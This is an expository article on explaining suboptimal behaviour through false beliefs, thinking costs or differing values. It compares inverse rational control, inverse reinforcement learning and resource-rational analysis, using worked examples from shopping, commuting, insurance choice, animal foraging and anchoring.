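# Resource-rational explanations of suboptimal behavior and their rivals

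## How one mistake can be explained by beliefs, by thinking costs or by values

Suboptimal behavior earns less, by a stated measure of reward, than the best behavior available. Commuters keep to slow routes, employees choose insurance plans that leave them with less money than another available plan would, and laboratory animals collect fewer rewards than their task allows. Economists, psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists all study such cases, and they disagree about the cause. Some hold that people and animals act rationally on false beliefs. Others use resource-rational analysis, which derives the mental strategy that best balances the quality of decisions against the computation they require. On that view, an apparent error can be a sensible way to save computation. Sceptics reply that many errors are not optimal in any sense. A simpler possibility is that the person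 made no mistake and wanted something other than what the observer assumed.

### Rewards, beliefs and policies

An agent is anything that chooses, whether a person, an animal or a program. Its reward function assigns each outcome or action a number for how much the agent values it. Economists call this utility. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probability of each action, in every situation. The agent's internal model is its set of assumptions about how the world works, which may be wrong. Its prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it sees the current evidence, such as how likely it thinks a shop is to be open on a Sunday before it tries the door.

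Neuroscientists have good reason to distinguish an animal's internal model of a task from the task itself. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) uses one set of parameters for the true task, which the experimenter knows, and another for the animal's model of it, which the experimenter must infer from the animal's behavior. The paper calls an animal "rational but not optimal" if it picks the action with the highest expected reward under a mistaken model. The paper's method, inverse rational control, infers the animal's rewards and model together.

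An analyst who knows an agent's rewards and internal model can work out its best policy. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse by inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behavior. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons for doing this: to understand how humans and animals learn, and to handle tasks such as cleaning a table, which people can demonstrate but nobody knows how to write a reward function for. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travelers' route preferences to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

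The inference needs an assumption about how the agent's goals lead to its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link the planner, and put all of a person's rationality and bias into it. Many economists assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Sometimes an analyst can establish one component independently and use it to infer another. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis players. An analyst can reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game and, with some restrictions on the form that beliefs can take, infer what the server believes about the odds from the choice of serve direction. This is harder to do for shoppers and commuters, whose goals are rarely that clear.

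Without such outside knowledge, the analyst can only find rationalizations, each a set of rewards, beliefs and limits under which the observed behavior is the best choice. The same behavior usually has several rationalizations, which researchers call degeneracy, or unidentifiability.

### One trip, three shoppers

A shopper can visit a near shop or a far one. The near shop is open, the shopper knows the way, and a visit is worth 7 after counting the walk. The shopper goes there, although the far shop is in fact open too. Three quite different shoppers would make this choice, one because of their beliefs, one because of thinking costs and one because of their values.

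For the shopper with thinking costs, the far shop is worth 10, but working out the route takes effort worth 4. That leaves 6, which is less than 7. The effort is a computational cost, which is the time, effort or precision an agent gives up by thinking more.

The shopper with a false belief also values the far shop at 10 and finds the route without effort, but thinks the shop has only a 0.6 chance of being open. A closed shop is worth nothing, so the trip's expected value is 0.6 × 10, which is again 6.

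The shopper with a lower value knows the way to the shop and that it is open, but a visit is worth only 6 to them, perhaps because they don't like the bread.

One formula covers all three explanations. If v is the value of the far shop, q the chance the shopper gives it of being open, and c the cost of working out the route, then going to the far shop is worth q × v − c. The shopper stays near whenever this is less than 7. Starting from v = 10, q = 1 and c = 0, the shopper will stay near if c alone rises above 3, q alone falls below 0.7, or v alone falls below 7.

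Watching more trips, even for a year, would not distinguish the three shoppers. Real choices are noisy, and a common model lets the probability of an option grow exponentially with its expected reward. With moderate noise (a coefficient of 1 on reward), each shopper goes to the near shop 73 percent of the time and the far shop 27 percent. An analyst who assumes correct beliefs and effortless thinking will conclude in every case that the far shop is worth less than 7, which is true for one shopper and wrong by more than 3 for the other two.

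Changing the situation does help. Suppose a sign outside the shopper's home shows the route, so that c falls to zero. Or suppose a trusted neighbor mentions that the far shop is open, so that q rises to 1.

| Shopper | Far shop offers at first | With the route on display | With news that the shop is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| With thinking costs | 10 − 4 = 6, stays near | 10, goes far | 6, stays near |
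| With a false belief | 0.6 × 10 = 6, stays near | 6, stays near | 10, goes far |
| With a lower value | 6, stays near | 6, stays near | 6, stays near |

The pattern is clear because each shopper has only one reason for staying near, but people can have several. A shopper who values the far shop at 9, gives it a 0.8 chance of being open and has a thinking cost of 1.2 for finding the way also starts at 6, and will switch after either the sign or the neighbor's news. A shopper with a value of 10, a chance of 0.6 and a cost of 4 starts at only 2. Either the sign or the news alone raises that to 6, so this person stays near both times and could be mistaken for the shopper with a lower value. Only the sign and the news together, which raise the far shop to 10, reveal the difference.

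People often make inferences of this kind about each other. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) showed 31 people a map on which a man walked toward a vegetarian cafe, turned off and ate at a donut store, although another branch of the store was closer to his starting point. Asked to explain his choice, some people wrote that he did not know about the closer branch, others that he might prefer the branch he chose, and others that he had been heading for the cafe and gave in to temptation on the way. A computer program that weighed preferences, beliefs and biases together ranked the same three explanations highest. The program had no term for the cost of thinking, so it could not have proposed that he had avoided the effort of comparing the routes.

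Traffic data allow still more explanations. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) describes a commuter who appears to avoid a toll road. The commuter may mind the price, face a deadline at a child's school, lack a vehicle, not know about the road, or be avoiding congestion caused by other drivers. The commuter may also have used the road during a gap in the GPS record. A sufficiently flexible reward function can fit the data equally well under any of these six explanations, and the analyst will then report that the commuter dislikes the road.

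### What the diagnosis changes

Suppose the near shop closes for good and everyone has to use the far one. The shopper with a false belief gains 3 on every trip, and the shopper with a lower value loses 1. The shopper with thinking costs also gains 3 per trip if someone supplies the route. Otherwise, the first trip yields 6 instead of 7, but a shopper who remembers the way gets 10 on each later trip and is ahead by 16 to 14 after two trips. So the shoppers with a false belief or a thinking cost would be better off at the far shop once they have the information they lack, but the shopper with a lower value would not. A one-time thinking cost of 4 can therefore explain a single trip to the near shop, but not a habit of going there, unless the shopper forgets the route each time or never looks beyond the next trip.

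The same problem arises in health insurance choices. Handel and Kolstad (2013), in *Health Insurance for "Humans"*, studied a firm with more than 50,000 employees who chose between two health plans. The plans covered the same doctors and treatments, but one gave fuller protection and cost more up front, while the other had a high deductible (the amount a patient pays before the insurance does). Many employees took the more expensive plan, although they could have expected to save a good deal with the other at little extra risk. If risk preferences alone explained these choices, the average employee would have to be risk-averse enough to turn down an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing anything more than $367.

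Handel and Kolstad then linked the choices to a survey they had sent to 4,500 of the employees. About 20 percent wrongly believed that the expensive plan gave access to more doctors and treatments, and another 30 percent were not sure. Many also expected the high-deductible plan to take up more of their time. Unlike a thinking cost, this hassle comes from using the plan, but it enters the calculation in the same way. Once the model included these beliefs and hassles, along with the tendency to stay in last year's plan, the loss that the average employee would accept in the gamble rose to $913, so most of what had looked like risk aversion was due to these other factors.

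The correction changes whether dropping the expensive plan, as the firm later did, appears justified. Handel and Kolstad estimate that the added risk would cost the average employee $62. Without the survey answers, the model's estimate is $148, or $511 if it also leaves out the habit of staying put. The policy also saves money, because people use less care when they have to pay more of the price. For the savings to outweigh the loss, demand for care would have to respond to price with an elasticity of at least 0.280 under the higher estimate of risk aversion, but only 0.178 under the corrected one. The RAND experiment, a well-known American study, found an elasticity of about 0.18, which is enough only under the corrected estimate. This reversal is fragile because it treats the care people give up as worthless. If they value it at the share of the price they would have paid, the thresholds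 rise to 0.407 and 0.258, both above the RAND figure. The correction's effect on estimated risk aversion does not depend on that assumption, although it could run in the opposite direction in a firm with other plans and other misunderstandings.

A strike on the London Underground in February 2014 had an effect similar to closing the near shop. It shut 171 of the 270 stations for all or part of two days and pushed many commuters onto routes they had not tried. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) uses travel-card records to follow commuters who had made exactly the same morning trip on all ten working days before the strike. A week after the strike ended, the share using a different route was about 5 percentage points higher among those it had forced to deviate than among the rest. Those who switched could have returned to their old route from the day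 after the strike, so it is hard to argue that they had preferred it all along.

That makes a difference in values unlikely for the people who switched, but either of the other explanations could still be right. A strike makes commuters work out another route, so thinking costs no longer deter them, and it also shows them how good the route is, which corrects a false belief. To choose between these explanations, Larcom and colleagues used the theory of optimal search, which says that a person should try a new option whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost of the trial. They put the average gain at 40 seconds a day, assumed that it would last four years, and converted it into money. A rational commuter with correct expectations would have passed up the trial only if a single day's experiment cost more than £380. They find this implausible, and even with an annual discount rate of 80 percent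 the figure stays near £100. The conversion relies on a study of how commuting affects life satisfaction, so the exact sum is not very reliable, but it would have to be many times too high for the trouble of trying a new route to explain the habit.

Larcom and colleagues suggest instead that commuters were too pessimistic about the alternatives, or that they were satisficing, meaning they stopped looking once they had found something good enough. A satisficer would be a fourth shopper in the example. This shopper settled on the near shop long ago, no longer compares, and may ignore both the sign and the neighbor's news. In the table they look just like the shopper with a lower value, but they would gain 3 by going to the far shop.

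Thinking costs may make a person's values much harder to infer, or they may add little to the existing ambiguity, since false beliefs already allow an analyst to fit many values to the same trip. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments is enough to determine its rewards up to a constant, but the proof applies to agents who plan well. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that when the planner is unknown, even observation in many environments may not determine the rewards. They mention that resource rationality might help, but doubt that anyone could make it work in practice. An observer can tell costly thinking from false belief in the shops example because the sign changes only the cost and the neighbor changes only the belief, whereas the London strike changed both at once.

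## The view that mistakes come from false beliefs

A shopper who stays near home because she wrongly believes the far shop is probably closed has reasoned well from a false belief. A group of neuroscientists thinks that many of the mistakes animals make in laboratories are of this kind. In an early version of the paper by Kwon and colleagues, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) put the idea in terms of control theory, saying that the animal solves a different control problem from the one the experimenter scores it on.

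This view has an advantage over measuring only how far an animal falls short of the best possible score, because it can explain what the animal is getting wrong. An analyst who has identified the animal's false model of the task can predict which actions will go wrong and in which direction, and can estimate what the animal believes at each moment. Neuroscientists can then look for those beliefs in the brain. *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques* (Shahidi et al., 2024) reports that a compressed version of the task in the monkeys' brain activity predicted their next choices better than the true state of the task did. This fits the idea that monkeys act on their own estimate of where the food is, but it doesn't show whether they make the best use of that estimate.

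### How inverse rational control works

In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) explain the method with a simulated forager and two feeding boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box. A color on the box gives a hint, with redder shades when food is more likely. The forager can wait, walk, or press a button to open the box it is standing at. Food adds 1 to the forager's reward, each press subtracts 0.3, and each walk between the boxes subtracts 0.4.

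This is a partially observable Markov decision process, a task in which the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the agent's action, and the agent sees only imperfect evidence of that state. The agent therefore needs a belief, which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in. After taking action a and seeing evidence o, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

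new belief in s′ ∝ P(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) × old belief in s

The sum predicts how the world will have changed, and the first factor adjusts the prediction to fit the evidence. Both use the agent's own assumptions about the task, so a mistaken assumption leads to a mistaken belief even if the agent calculates correctly.

In the simulation, food appeared in an empty first box with probability 0.15 per time step and vanished from a full one with probability 0.05. The forager assumed 0.2 and 0.1. Two steps after emptying the box, and leaving the color aside, it would estimate the chance of food at 0.34, when the true chance is 0.27. Considered alone, a press then seems to gain 0.04 on average but loses 0.03. A forager that considered one press at a time would therefore press too early, even though its choice would be right given its beliefs.

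The analyst knows neither the forager's assumptions nor its costs, and has to consider many candidates, each a pair of an internal model and a reward function. For every candidate the analyst computes the best policy, this time with full planning ahead: the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best way to continue from the belief that results. The analyst then runs the recorded evidence through the candidate's belief update and checks how probable its policy makes the actions that the forager actually took. If θ stands for the candidate's parameters, bₜ for its belief at time t and π for its policy, the score is

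log-likelihood(θ) = Σₜ log π(aₜ | bₜ; θ)

An optimal policy would give zero probability to every suboptimal action, so a single such action by the forager would rule out the candidate. Wu and colleagues therefore let the forager occasionally choose a worse action, less often the more the forager would lose by it. Their search alternates between estimating the forager's beliefs from the current parameters and using those beliefs to improve the parameters, until the score stops rising.

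Tasks with boxes and button presses allow only a few actions. Kwon and colleagues extended the method to continuous movement, where solving the task separately for every candidate set of parameters would take far too long. They instead trained one pair of neural networks on simulated tasks with randomly drawn parameters, which the networks also received as input. After training, the networks could supply a nearly optimal action for any candidate. Because the experimenter cannot see what the animal's senses register, the method averages over 50 simulated sequences of observations.

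### What the method has recovered

Wu and colleagues used 5,000 time steps of behavior to recover parameters close to those they had given the forager. The fit overestimated how often the forager expected food to appear and underestimated how often it expected food to vanish, but too high a penalty for pressing offset both errors. A second simulated forager with these wrong parameters pressed, walked and rested about as often as the first. Wu and colleagues attribute the discrepancy in the parameters to limited data.

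A false belief and a different pressing cost can lead to the same behavior. In the example above, a forager could know the true rates but have a slightly lower pressing cost of 0.25. If this forager and the mistaken one both judge one press at a time and ignore the colors, both will first press two steps after emptying the first box and three steps after emptying the second. Colors can distinguish them, but only barely. One step after emptying the first box, a color 1.8 times as likely when food is present as when it is absent would lead the mistaken forager to press and the accurate one to wait. Such moments are rare, so more data help tell the two foragers apart.

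To study continuous movement, Kwon and colleagues used a task called catching fireflies. A target appears briefly on the ground of a virtual world, and the agent has to steer to where it was and stop. There are no landmarks, so the agent must work out its position from the apparent motion of the ground. Using 500 fireflies, with 5 to 15 time points each, the method closely recovered the parameters of simulated agents. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) reports similar success with foraging and adds simulated neural activity.

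All of these agents were built to be rational, so the results show that the method works when its main assumption holds, but not whether animals satisfy that assumption. Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the firefly paper, called the paper borderline because it lacked real data, and one noted that problems of this type are usually under-constrained. Daptardar and colleagues concede that inferring rewards and internal model together is generally ill-posed and can be solved only if the analyst restricts the candidates enough. They add that a good fit to real data would not prove that the animal's policy belongs to the family of rational policies. Some researchers doubt that there is an internal model to find. *The illusion of internal models in biological movement* argues that animals move by coordinating body and surroundings as the context demands, without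 simulating either. In that case, the fitted parameters would still summarize the behavior, but they would not describe anything the animal assumes.

Chen (2022), in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, later applied the method to real data and reports that the fitted model captured the behavior of monkeys steering with a joystick. The monkeys changed how much weight they gave to what they saw when the controls behaved unexpectedly, and they valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. The second finding is about values, so the method does not attribute every mistake to belief.

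Chen, Noel and colleagues (2024), in *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, gave the task to 14 autistic people and 25 others. The autistic participants took more strongly curved paths and accelerated faster at the start. According to the fit, they had lower estimates of their own turning speed and lower costs for moving the joystick. But the difference between the groups on any single parameter was small compared with the uncertainty of the estimate, and Chen and colleagues could separate the groups better only by combining parameters. With 39 people and eight or more parameters, a search for the best combination will often find some separation by chance, so the result needs a test on new participants.

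### Why a false model can last

An animal may keep making a wrong assumption even when it repeatedly loses food as a result, perhaps because the assumption serves it well everywhere else. In an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2021), *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*, Pitkow said that traditional laboratory tasks are very unnatural, and that behavior that seems irrational in them might be a perfectly good thing to do in the wild. Wu and colleagues give the example of an animal that expects reward rates to drift although the experimenter holds them fixed. People may be especially prone to this kind of mistake. Pitkow suggests that animals sometimes outperform humans in experiments because humans assume the world is more complex than it is in the experiment.

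The argument is plausible, but it is too easy to make after the fact. Pitkow says that when behavior looks irrational, researchers may not have found the right reason yet, and that it is incredibly hard to model the wild. If nobody has measured the usual environment, researchers can claim that almost any error suits it. They can test the argument by measuring that environment first and using it to predict the direction and size of the error.

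A false model can also last because the agent sees too little evidence against it, or none. The forager that presses two steps after emptying the first box expects to find food 34 percent of the time and finds it 27 percent of the time. It would need more than 150 presses at that delay to distinguish the gap clearly from chance. Its optimism still produces evidence that could correct the model, whereas a forager that thinks the box refills slowly will wait too long and never learn what it would have found earlier. Similarly, a London commuter who was too pessimistic about other routes had no occasion to find out until the strike.

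### Illness as sound inference from unusual beliefs

In *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) apply the view to psychiatry. They distinguish faulty inference from sound inference based on a faulty model, and argue that a patient may reason soundly from unhelpful beliefs. Such beliefs could come from a person's early development, from limits on what human brains can represent, or from priors that conflict with sensory evidence, as in perceptual illusions.

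Schwartenbeck and colleagues use a game of four or eight rounds as their example. The player starts with an offer of between 9 and 35 pence and can accept it or wait for one of 80 pence, at the risk that the first offer is withdrawn and the player gets nothing. As the player waits, the high offer becomes less likely and withdrawal more likely. They fitted a model to each participant's choices to estimate what the participant expected about these risks and how confident the participant was that a plan of waiting would succeed. The more confident participants waited longer.

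Schwartenbeck and colleagues then simulated players with unusual beliefs. Players with little confidence took the first offer early and at irregular times, which resembles the impulsive choices of people with addictions. Players who thought a withdrawal unlikely waited too long, as overconfident gamblers might. Schwartenbeck and colleagues predict that addiction combines the two. A third group of simulated players expected a withdrawal and also accepted early, which they suggest might resemble obsessive-compulsive disorder. If they are right, two patients could make nearly the same choices and need different treatment, one for low confidence and the other for excessive fear of loss. A player who accepts early also never learns whether the high offer would have come, so the fear would be slow to fade. The addiction results come from simulations, not from tests on patients.

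Schwartenbeck and colleagues support their approach with complete class theorems, which suggest that any behavior one can describe with a loss function (a measure of how bad each outcome is) is optimal under some prior beliefs. Because the analyst is guaranteed to be able to find a suitable belief, finding one is weak evidence that the patient holds it. The theory behind their simulations adds to this problem because it represents an agent's goals as beliefs that the agent will end up in the states it wants. A person who cares little about 80 pence and a person who does not expect to get it can then both count as having unusual beliefs. To tell them apart, a researcher needs separate evidence of what people believe, such as Handel and Kolstad's survey of the insured employees, or has to tell the players the true odds and see whether they change their choices.

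### The price of thinking

Inverse rational control penalizes the animal for movement but not for computation. Pitkow acknowledged to Cashin-Garbutt that the method assumes the animal does as well as possible given its observations and its model of the task. Doing so can take a great deal of computation. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that for decision problems with continuous states and actions, the computation needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables, whatever the algorithm. The firefly task has roughly five state variables and two controls, not counting the animal's uncertainty. For a problem with exactly those numbers, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on worst-case computation by 2¹², or 4,096.

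Few tasks are as hard as the worst case, and practice can replace calculation. The networks that Kwon and colleagues trained needed many simulated trials to learn a good policy but little computation to use it afterwards. A monkey that has chased thousands of fireflies may be in the same position, so the assumption of optimal planning is easier to accept for well-trained animals than for a person who meets a problem for the first time. When the assumption is wrong, the method will give the wrong explanation for behavior. If a forager rarely checks a box because planning is tiring, fitting a model that leaves out the effort of planning will wrongly suggest that the forager dislikes pressing the button or expects little food.

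In practice the method already includes some limits on computation. Wu and colleagues divide the forager's beliefs into a small number of levels, partly to make their own calculations feasible and partly because an animal is unlikely to distinguish 70 percent confidence from 80. Kwon and colleagues use an extended Kalman filter, which approximates the animal's belief with a bell curve, and say that this lets them imitate the brain's bounded rationality. One NeurIPS reviewer also read the filter as a limit on what the agent can compute. This limit probably matters little in the firefly task, since a more flexible approximation gave similar results.

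Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, point out that Kwon and colleagues' agents have perfect memory, and they build an agent whose memory of past observations decays. It applies Bayes' rule to what it still remembers and chooses almost optimally given the resulting belief, like a person who searches the wrong rooms for a phone after forgetting where they last used it. In a simulated maze where the agent had to remember an object and then turn toward the matching exit, Zhu and colleagues recovered the strength of the agent's memory from fewer than 100 steps. They had given their method the layout of the maze and the general form of the forgetting, which made the inference much easier.

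This agent's poor memory causes its false belief, so false belief and limited computation are parts of one explanation of its behavior. But Zhu's agent cannot try harder to remember when more is at stake, and Wu's forager cannot make its beliefs more precise when the food is better. Their limits are fixed, whereas in resource-rational analysis an agent can gain precision or memory by using more resources.

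## The view that mistakes come from limited computation

A student who guesses at a homework question may work on the same question for half an hour in an exam. According to resource-rational analysis, such changes in effort are a sensible response to the stakes.

### From satisficing to bounded optimality

In the 1950s the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that people cannot choose as classical economics requires, because the calculations are too long. Finding the best move in chess would mean considering about 10¹²⁰ continuations. Simon called his alternative bounded rationality. A boundedly rational person might satisfice, which means taking the first option that is good enough, as some London commuters may have done. Simon also wrote that part of what we call the environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism". A good strategy therefore has to suit the mind's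 limits as well as the outside world.

Simon's principle does not specify which shortcut a person will take. In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented many systematic errors and attributed them to heuristics, quick rules that often work but sometimes fail. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, object that psychologists have proposed so many heuristics that it is hard to predict which one people will use in a new situation.

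In 1990, the psychologist John Anderson had proposed a different approach, rational analysis, which starts from a person's goal and environment, derives the best behavior, and compares it with what people do. It worked well for memory. The chance of needing a fact again depends on how often and how recently it has come up, and people recall facts faster and more accurately when that chance is high. But Anderson assumed as few limits on computation as possible. According to *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman, 2015), he introduced them mainly to justify approximating difficult probability calculations, so his method could not explain errors caused by the limits themselves.

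In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian (1995) argued that perfect rationality was a poor foundation for artificial intelligence because no real machine could achieve it. They proposed bounded optimality instead. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program its machine could run would do better at its task. The best program need not calculate the best action. A chess program that examined every continuation would never make a move, and would lose to one that looked a few moves ahead.

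### The best mind and the best heuristic

Lieder and Griffiths apply bounded optimality to people. If M is the set of minds that a person's brain could support, the best of them is

m* = the m in M that maximizes 𝔼[u(life) | m, environment]

Here 𝔼 is the expected value, "life" is the whole sequence of situations the person goes through, and u is how much the person values that sequence. The formula has no separate penalty for thinking. The world keeps changing while the person deliberates, so thinking slowly already lowers the expected value by making the person miss opportunities.

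Nobody can optimize over a whole lifetime in practice. Lieder and Griffiths therefore divide life into episodes and look for the best heuristic for a single decision:

h* = the h in H that maximizes 𝔼[u(result) | h, s, environment] − 𝔼[cost(t, ρ, λ) | h, s, environment]

H contains the heuristics the brain can run, and s is what the person observes and believes at the start. The cost depends on how long the heuristic takes (t), which mental resources it occupies (ρ), and how much those resources would be worth per unit of time in other uses (λ).

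The shopper for whom thinking takes effort does better to go to the usual shop if there is only one trip, but over a lifetime of shopping does better to work out the route to the far shop once. The two formulas give the same answer only if the result of the first trip includes the value of having learned the route. Lieder and Griffiths allow for this by counting a change in belief as a possible result.

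A third formula drops the assumption that the heuristic suits the true environment. People know their environment only through information i, which comes from their own experience, from other people and from evolution. The best heuristic is then the one that does best on average over all the environments that i leaves possible:

h* = the h in H that maximizes 𝔼[ 𝔼[u(result) | h, s, environment] − 𝔼[cost(t, ρ, λ) | h, s, environment] | i ]

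The outer expectation is taken over environments, so a shopper who has twice found the far shop closed might do well, by this standard, never to consider it, even if it is now open every day. This version therefore includes mistakes from limited experience as well as from limited thought.

Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good heuristics for most decisions, and that people use these heuristics without solving these equations each time. Finding the best heuristic would usually take more thought than the decision itself, and working out how much thought to give to that would raise the same problem again. In the search theory that Larcom and colleagues applied to London commuters, by contrast, the commuters do the calculating themselves.

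The proposal also makes the view harder to test, because the analyst needs evidence about the situations that shaped a heuristic. Explanations based on false beliefs that suit an animal's usual environment require the same kind of evidence. Lieder and Griffiths expect people to be only approximately resource-rational, because learning and evolution have limits too.

### The five steps

An analyst applying these ideas first describes the problem that a mental ability solves and what an ideal solution would be. The analyst then proposes a set of basic mental operations, assumes how much time and effort each one takes, and states how much a more accurate answer is worth. Finally, the analyst derives the strategy that best balances accuracy against time and effort, compares its predictions with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match.

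Lieder and Griffiths give the example of people choosing between bets whose payoffs depend on the color of a ball drawn from an urn. The payoffs are hidden, and people click to reveal them one at a time. Revealing them all would identify the bet with the highest expected payoff, but each click takes time and effort. A computer searched for the strategy that best balances the payoff against that time and effort. For small stakes, with one color much more likely than the others, it found a strategy that psychologists had not described before, in which a person checks only what each bet pays if the most likely color is drawn and takes the first bet that pays enough. A later experiment found that people use this strategy on the kind of problem where it is best. This is better evidence than an explanation of an already known error, because the analysis came before the experiment.

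The rule for when to stop revising the model matters because an analyst who kept adding cognitive limits could make almost any error look optimal. Griffiths and colleagues note that Anderson's procedure had no such rule. Lieder and Griffiths let the analyst stop once the model represents the known limits realistically, even if people still fall well short of its predictions. The analyst can then conclude that people are not making the best use of their resources.

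Lieder and Griffiths call resource rationality a method for building models, not a finished theory, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. In a later book, *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths (2026) present resource-rational analysis as an alternative to explaining people's behavior with long lists of biases.

### How many possibilities to imagine

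A driver on the way to the airport has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel. The driver could imagine how the traffic might look today and take the route that would be faster. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, call each imagined possibility a sample, and assume that possibilities come to mind in proportion to their probability. A driver who draws several samples takes the route that is faster in most of them. Vul and colleagues asked how many samples such a driver should draw.

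Let p be the probability that the better bet, say the tunnel, turns out to be faster, and q the probability that most of the samples favor it. The driver then chooses correctly with probability

q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

With one sample, q equals p. If p is 0.7, one sample gives the right answer 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a driver who always takes the tunnel. More samples help most at intermediate values like this one. Even many samples help little if p is close to 0.5, and if p is close to 1, the first sample almost always gives the right answer.

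The driver does not know p in advance. If all values of p are equally likely, a guess is right half the time, one sample raises this to 2/3, and three samples raise it to 7/10. Unlimited samples would raise it to 3/4. The first sample therefore adds about 17 percentage points, two thirds of the possible gain, and the next two together add only about 3.

To see when samples are worth their time, suppose that someone has 100 seconds to make as many decisions as possible, earns $1 for each correct one and loses nothing for mistakes. Each sample takes one second. If acting on a decision also takes one second, guessing produces 100 decisions and $50. Drawing one sample each time halves the number of decisions, so even perfect accuracy could not earn more than $50. When acting takes longer, a second of thought delays the next decision by a smaller proportion. The formula gives these average earnings:

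| Time to act on each decision | Guessing | One sample | Three samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $50.00 | $33.33 | $17.50 |
| 10 seconds | $5.00 | $6.06 | $5.38 |
| 60 seconds | $0.83 | $1.09 | $1.11 |

Guessing is best if acting takes less than 3 seconds, and one sample is best if it takes between 3 and 39 seconds. If a wrong answer costs $1, guessing earns nothing on average, and one sample is best if acting takes up to 9 seconds. (Vul and colleagues put the cut-offs at about 2 seconds for starting to sample when there is no penalty, and about 10 seconds for taking more than one sample when there is.) They also found that taking few samples does well over a wide range of costs in choices among as many as 32 options. Someone who instead stops sampling as soon as one of two options is far enough ahead earns slightly more but still draws about as few samples.

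Deciding from a single sample could explain a well-known error called probability matching. If one lever pays off 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent, many people pull the first lever on about 70 percent of trials, although they would earn more by always pulling it. Someone who drew one sample before each choice would do the same. Vul and colleagues see the same pattern in predictions of everyday quantities, such as how long a cake will bake if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The middle answer is close to the best prediction, but individual answers vary about as much as the possible baking times do.

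The variation suggests that people sample, but it does not show that they draw the best number of samples. The best number depends on how long each sample takes, which Vul and colleagues assume rather than measure.

### Limits and prices

In the formula for the best heuristic, the set H leaves out whatever the brain cannot run, and the cost term accounts for the time and other resources needed to run the rest. Griffiths and colleagues emphasize this second constraint, while a related approach called computational rationality looks for the best strategy that a particular mental architecture can carry out.

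A limit and a price can lead to the same behavior. The person with 100 seconds pays nothing for a sample, but each sample leaves less time for other decisions. When each action takes 10 seconds, the best strategy earns $6.06 in 100 seconds, so a second is worth about 6 cents. A person who has no deadline but pays 6 cents per sample would earn 50 cents per decision by guessing, 61 cents by drawing one sample, and 52 cents by drawing three, after paying for any samples. This person therefore also draws one sample. In general, a limit on total thinking works like a price, as long as each further bit of thinking helps less than the one before. Economists call this price the shadow price of the limit.

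Suppose a third person can never draw more than one sample per decision. At stakes of $1, this person behaves like the other two. But if a $10 decision comes up, the person who pays 6 cents per sample should draw five, and the person with the 100 seconds should also take time from the $1 decisions to think about it. The third person can still draw only one sample. Changing the stakes of one decision can reveal whether the limit applies to each decision or to all of them together.

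Raising all the stakes at once affects the other two people differently. If every decision is worth ten times as much, each second is too, so one sample is still best for the person with 100 seconds. For the person who pays a fixed 6 cents, five samples are now best.

Vul and colleagues compared 25 earlier studies of probability matching and found that people came closer to always choosing the better option when they had more to gain from doing so. The correlation between the stakes and the estimated number of samples was 0.61, which counts against a strict limit of one sample per decision. The result fits the assumption that the time each sample takes has a fixed value better than the assumption that total time is fixed. The first assumption is plausible if participants who finish early can go home and do something else. But the studies differed in many other ways, and Vul and colleagues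 used each study's odds of reward to calculate both the stakes and the number of samples, so the calculation may have produced part of the correlation.

### Anchoring as stopping early

Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number the wheel landed on. People then estimated the percentage, and those who had seen a high number gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman called this anchoring and suggested that people start from the number they have just considered and adjust it too little.

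Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, reached a similar account by revising the sampling model. Vul and colleagues assume that each sample comes from exactly the right distribution, but a computer may need thousands of steps to produce one such sample. Lieder and colleagues therefore treated the single step as the basic mental operation. In each step, the person considers a small random change to their current guess. They adopt the new value if it seems more probable, and otherwise adopt it with a probability equal to the ratio of its probability to that of the current guess. This is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which statisticians commonly use to draw samples. After enough steps, the starting guess no longer affects the result.

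The bias toward the starting point shrinks by a roughly constant proportion at each step, while the time spent grows by a constant amount. If M is the initial bias, r the proportion that remains after each step, and c the cost of a step in units of error, the total cost of taking i steps is roughly

M × rⁱ + c × i

This is lowest when the remaining bias, M × rⁱ, equals c / ln(1/r). For example, suppose a guess starts 10 units from the right answer, each step removes a fifth of the remaining bias, and the time for each step counts as much as half a unit of error. It is then best to stop after seven steps, with a bias of 2.1. If the time for each step counts twice as much, it is best to stop after four, with a bias of 4.1. In both cases the person could reduce the bias further, but the extra time would outweigh the gain in accuracy.

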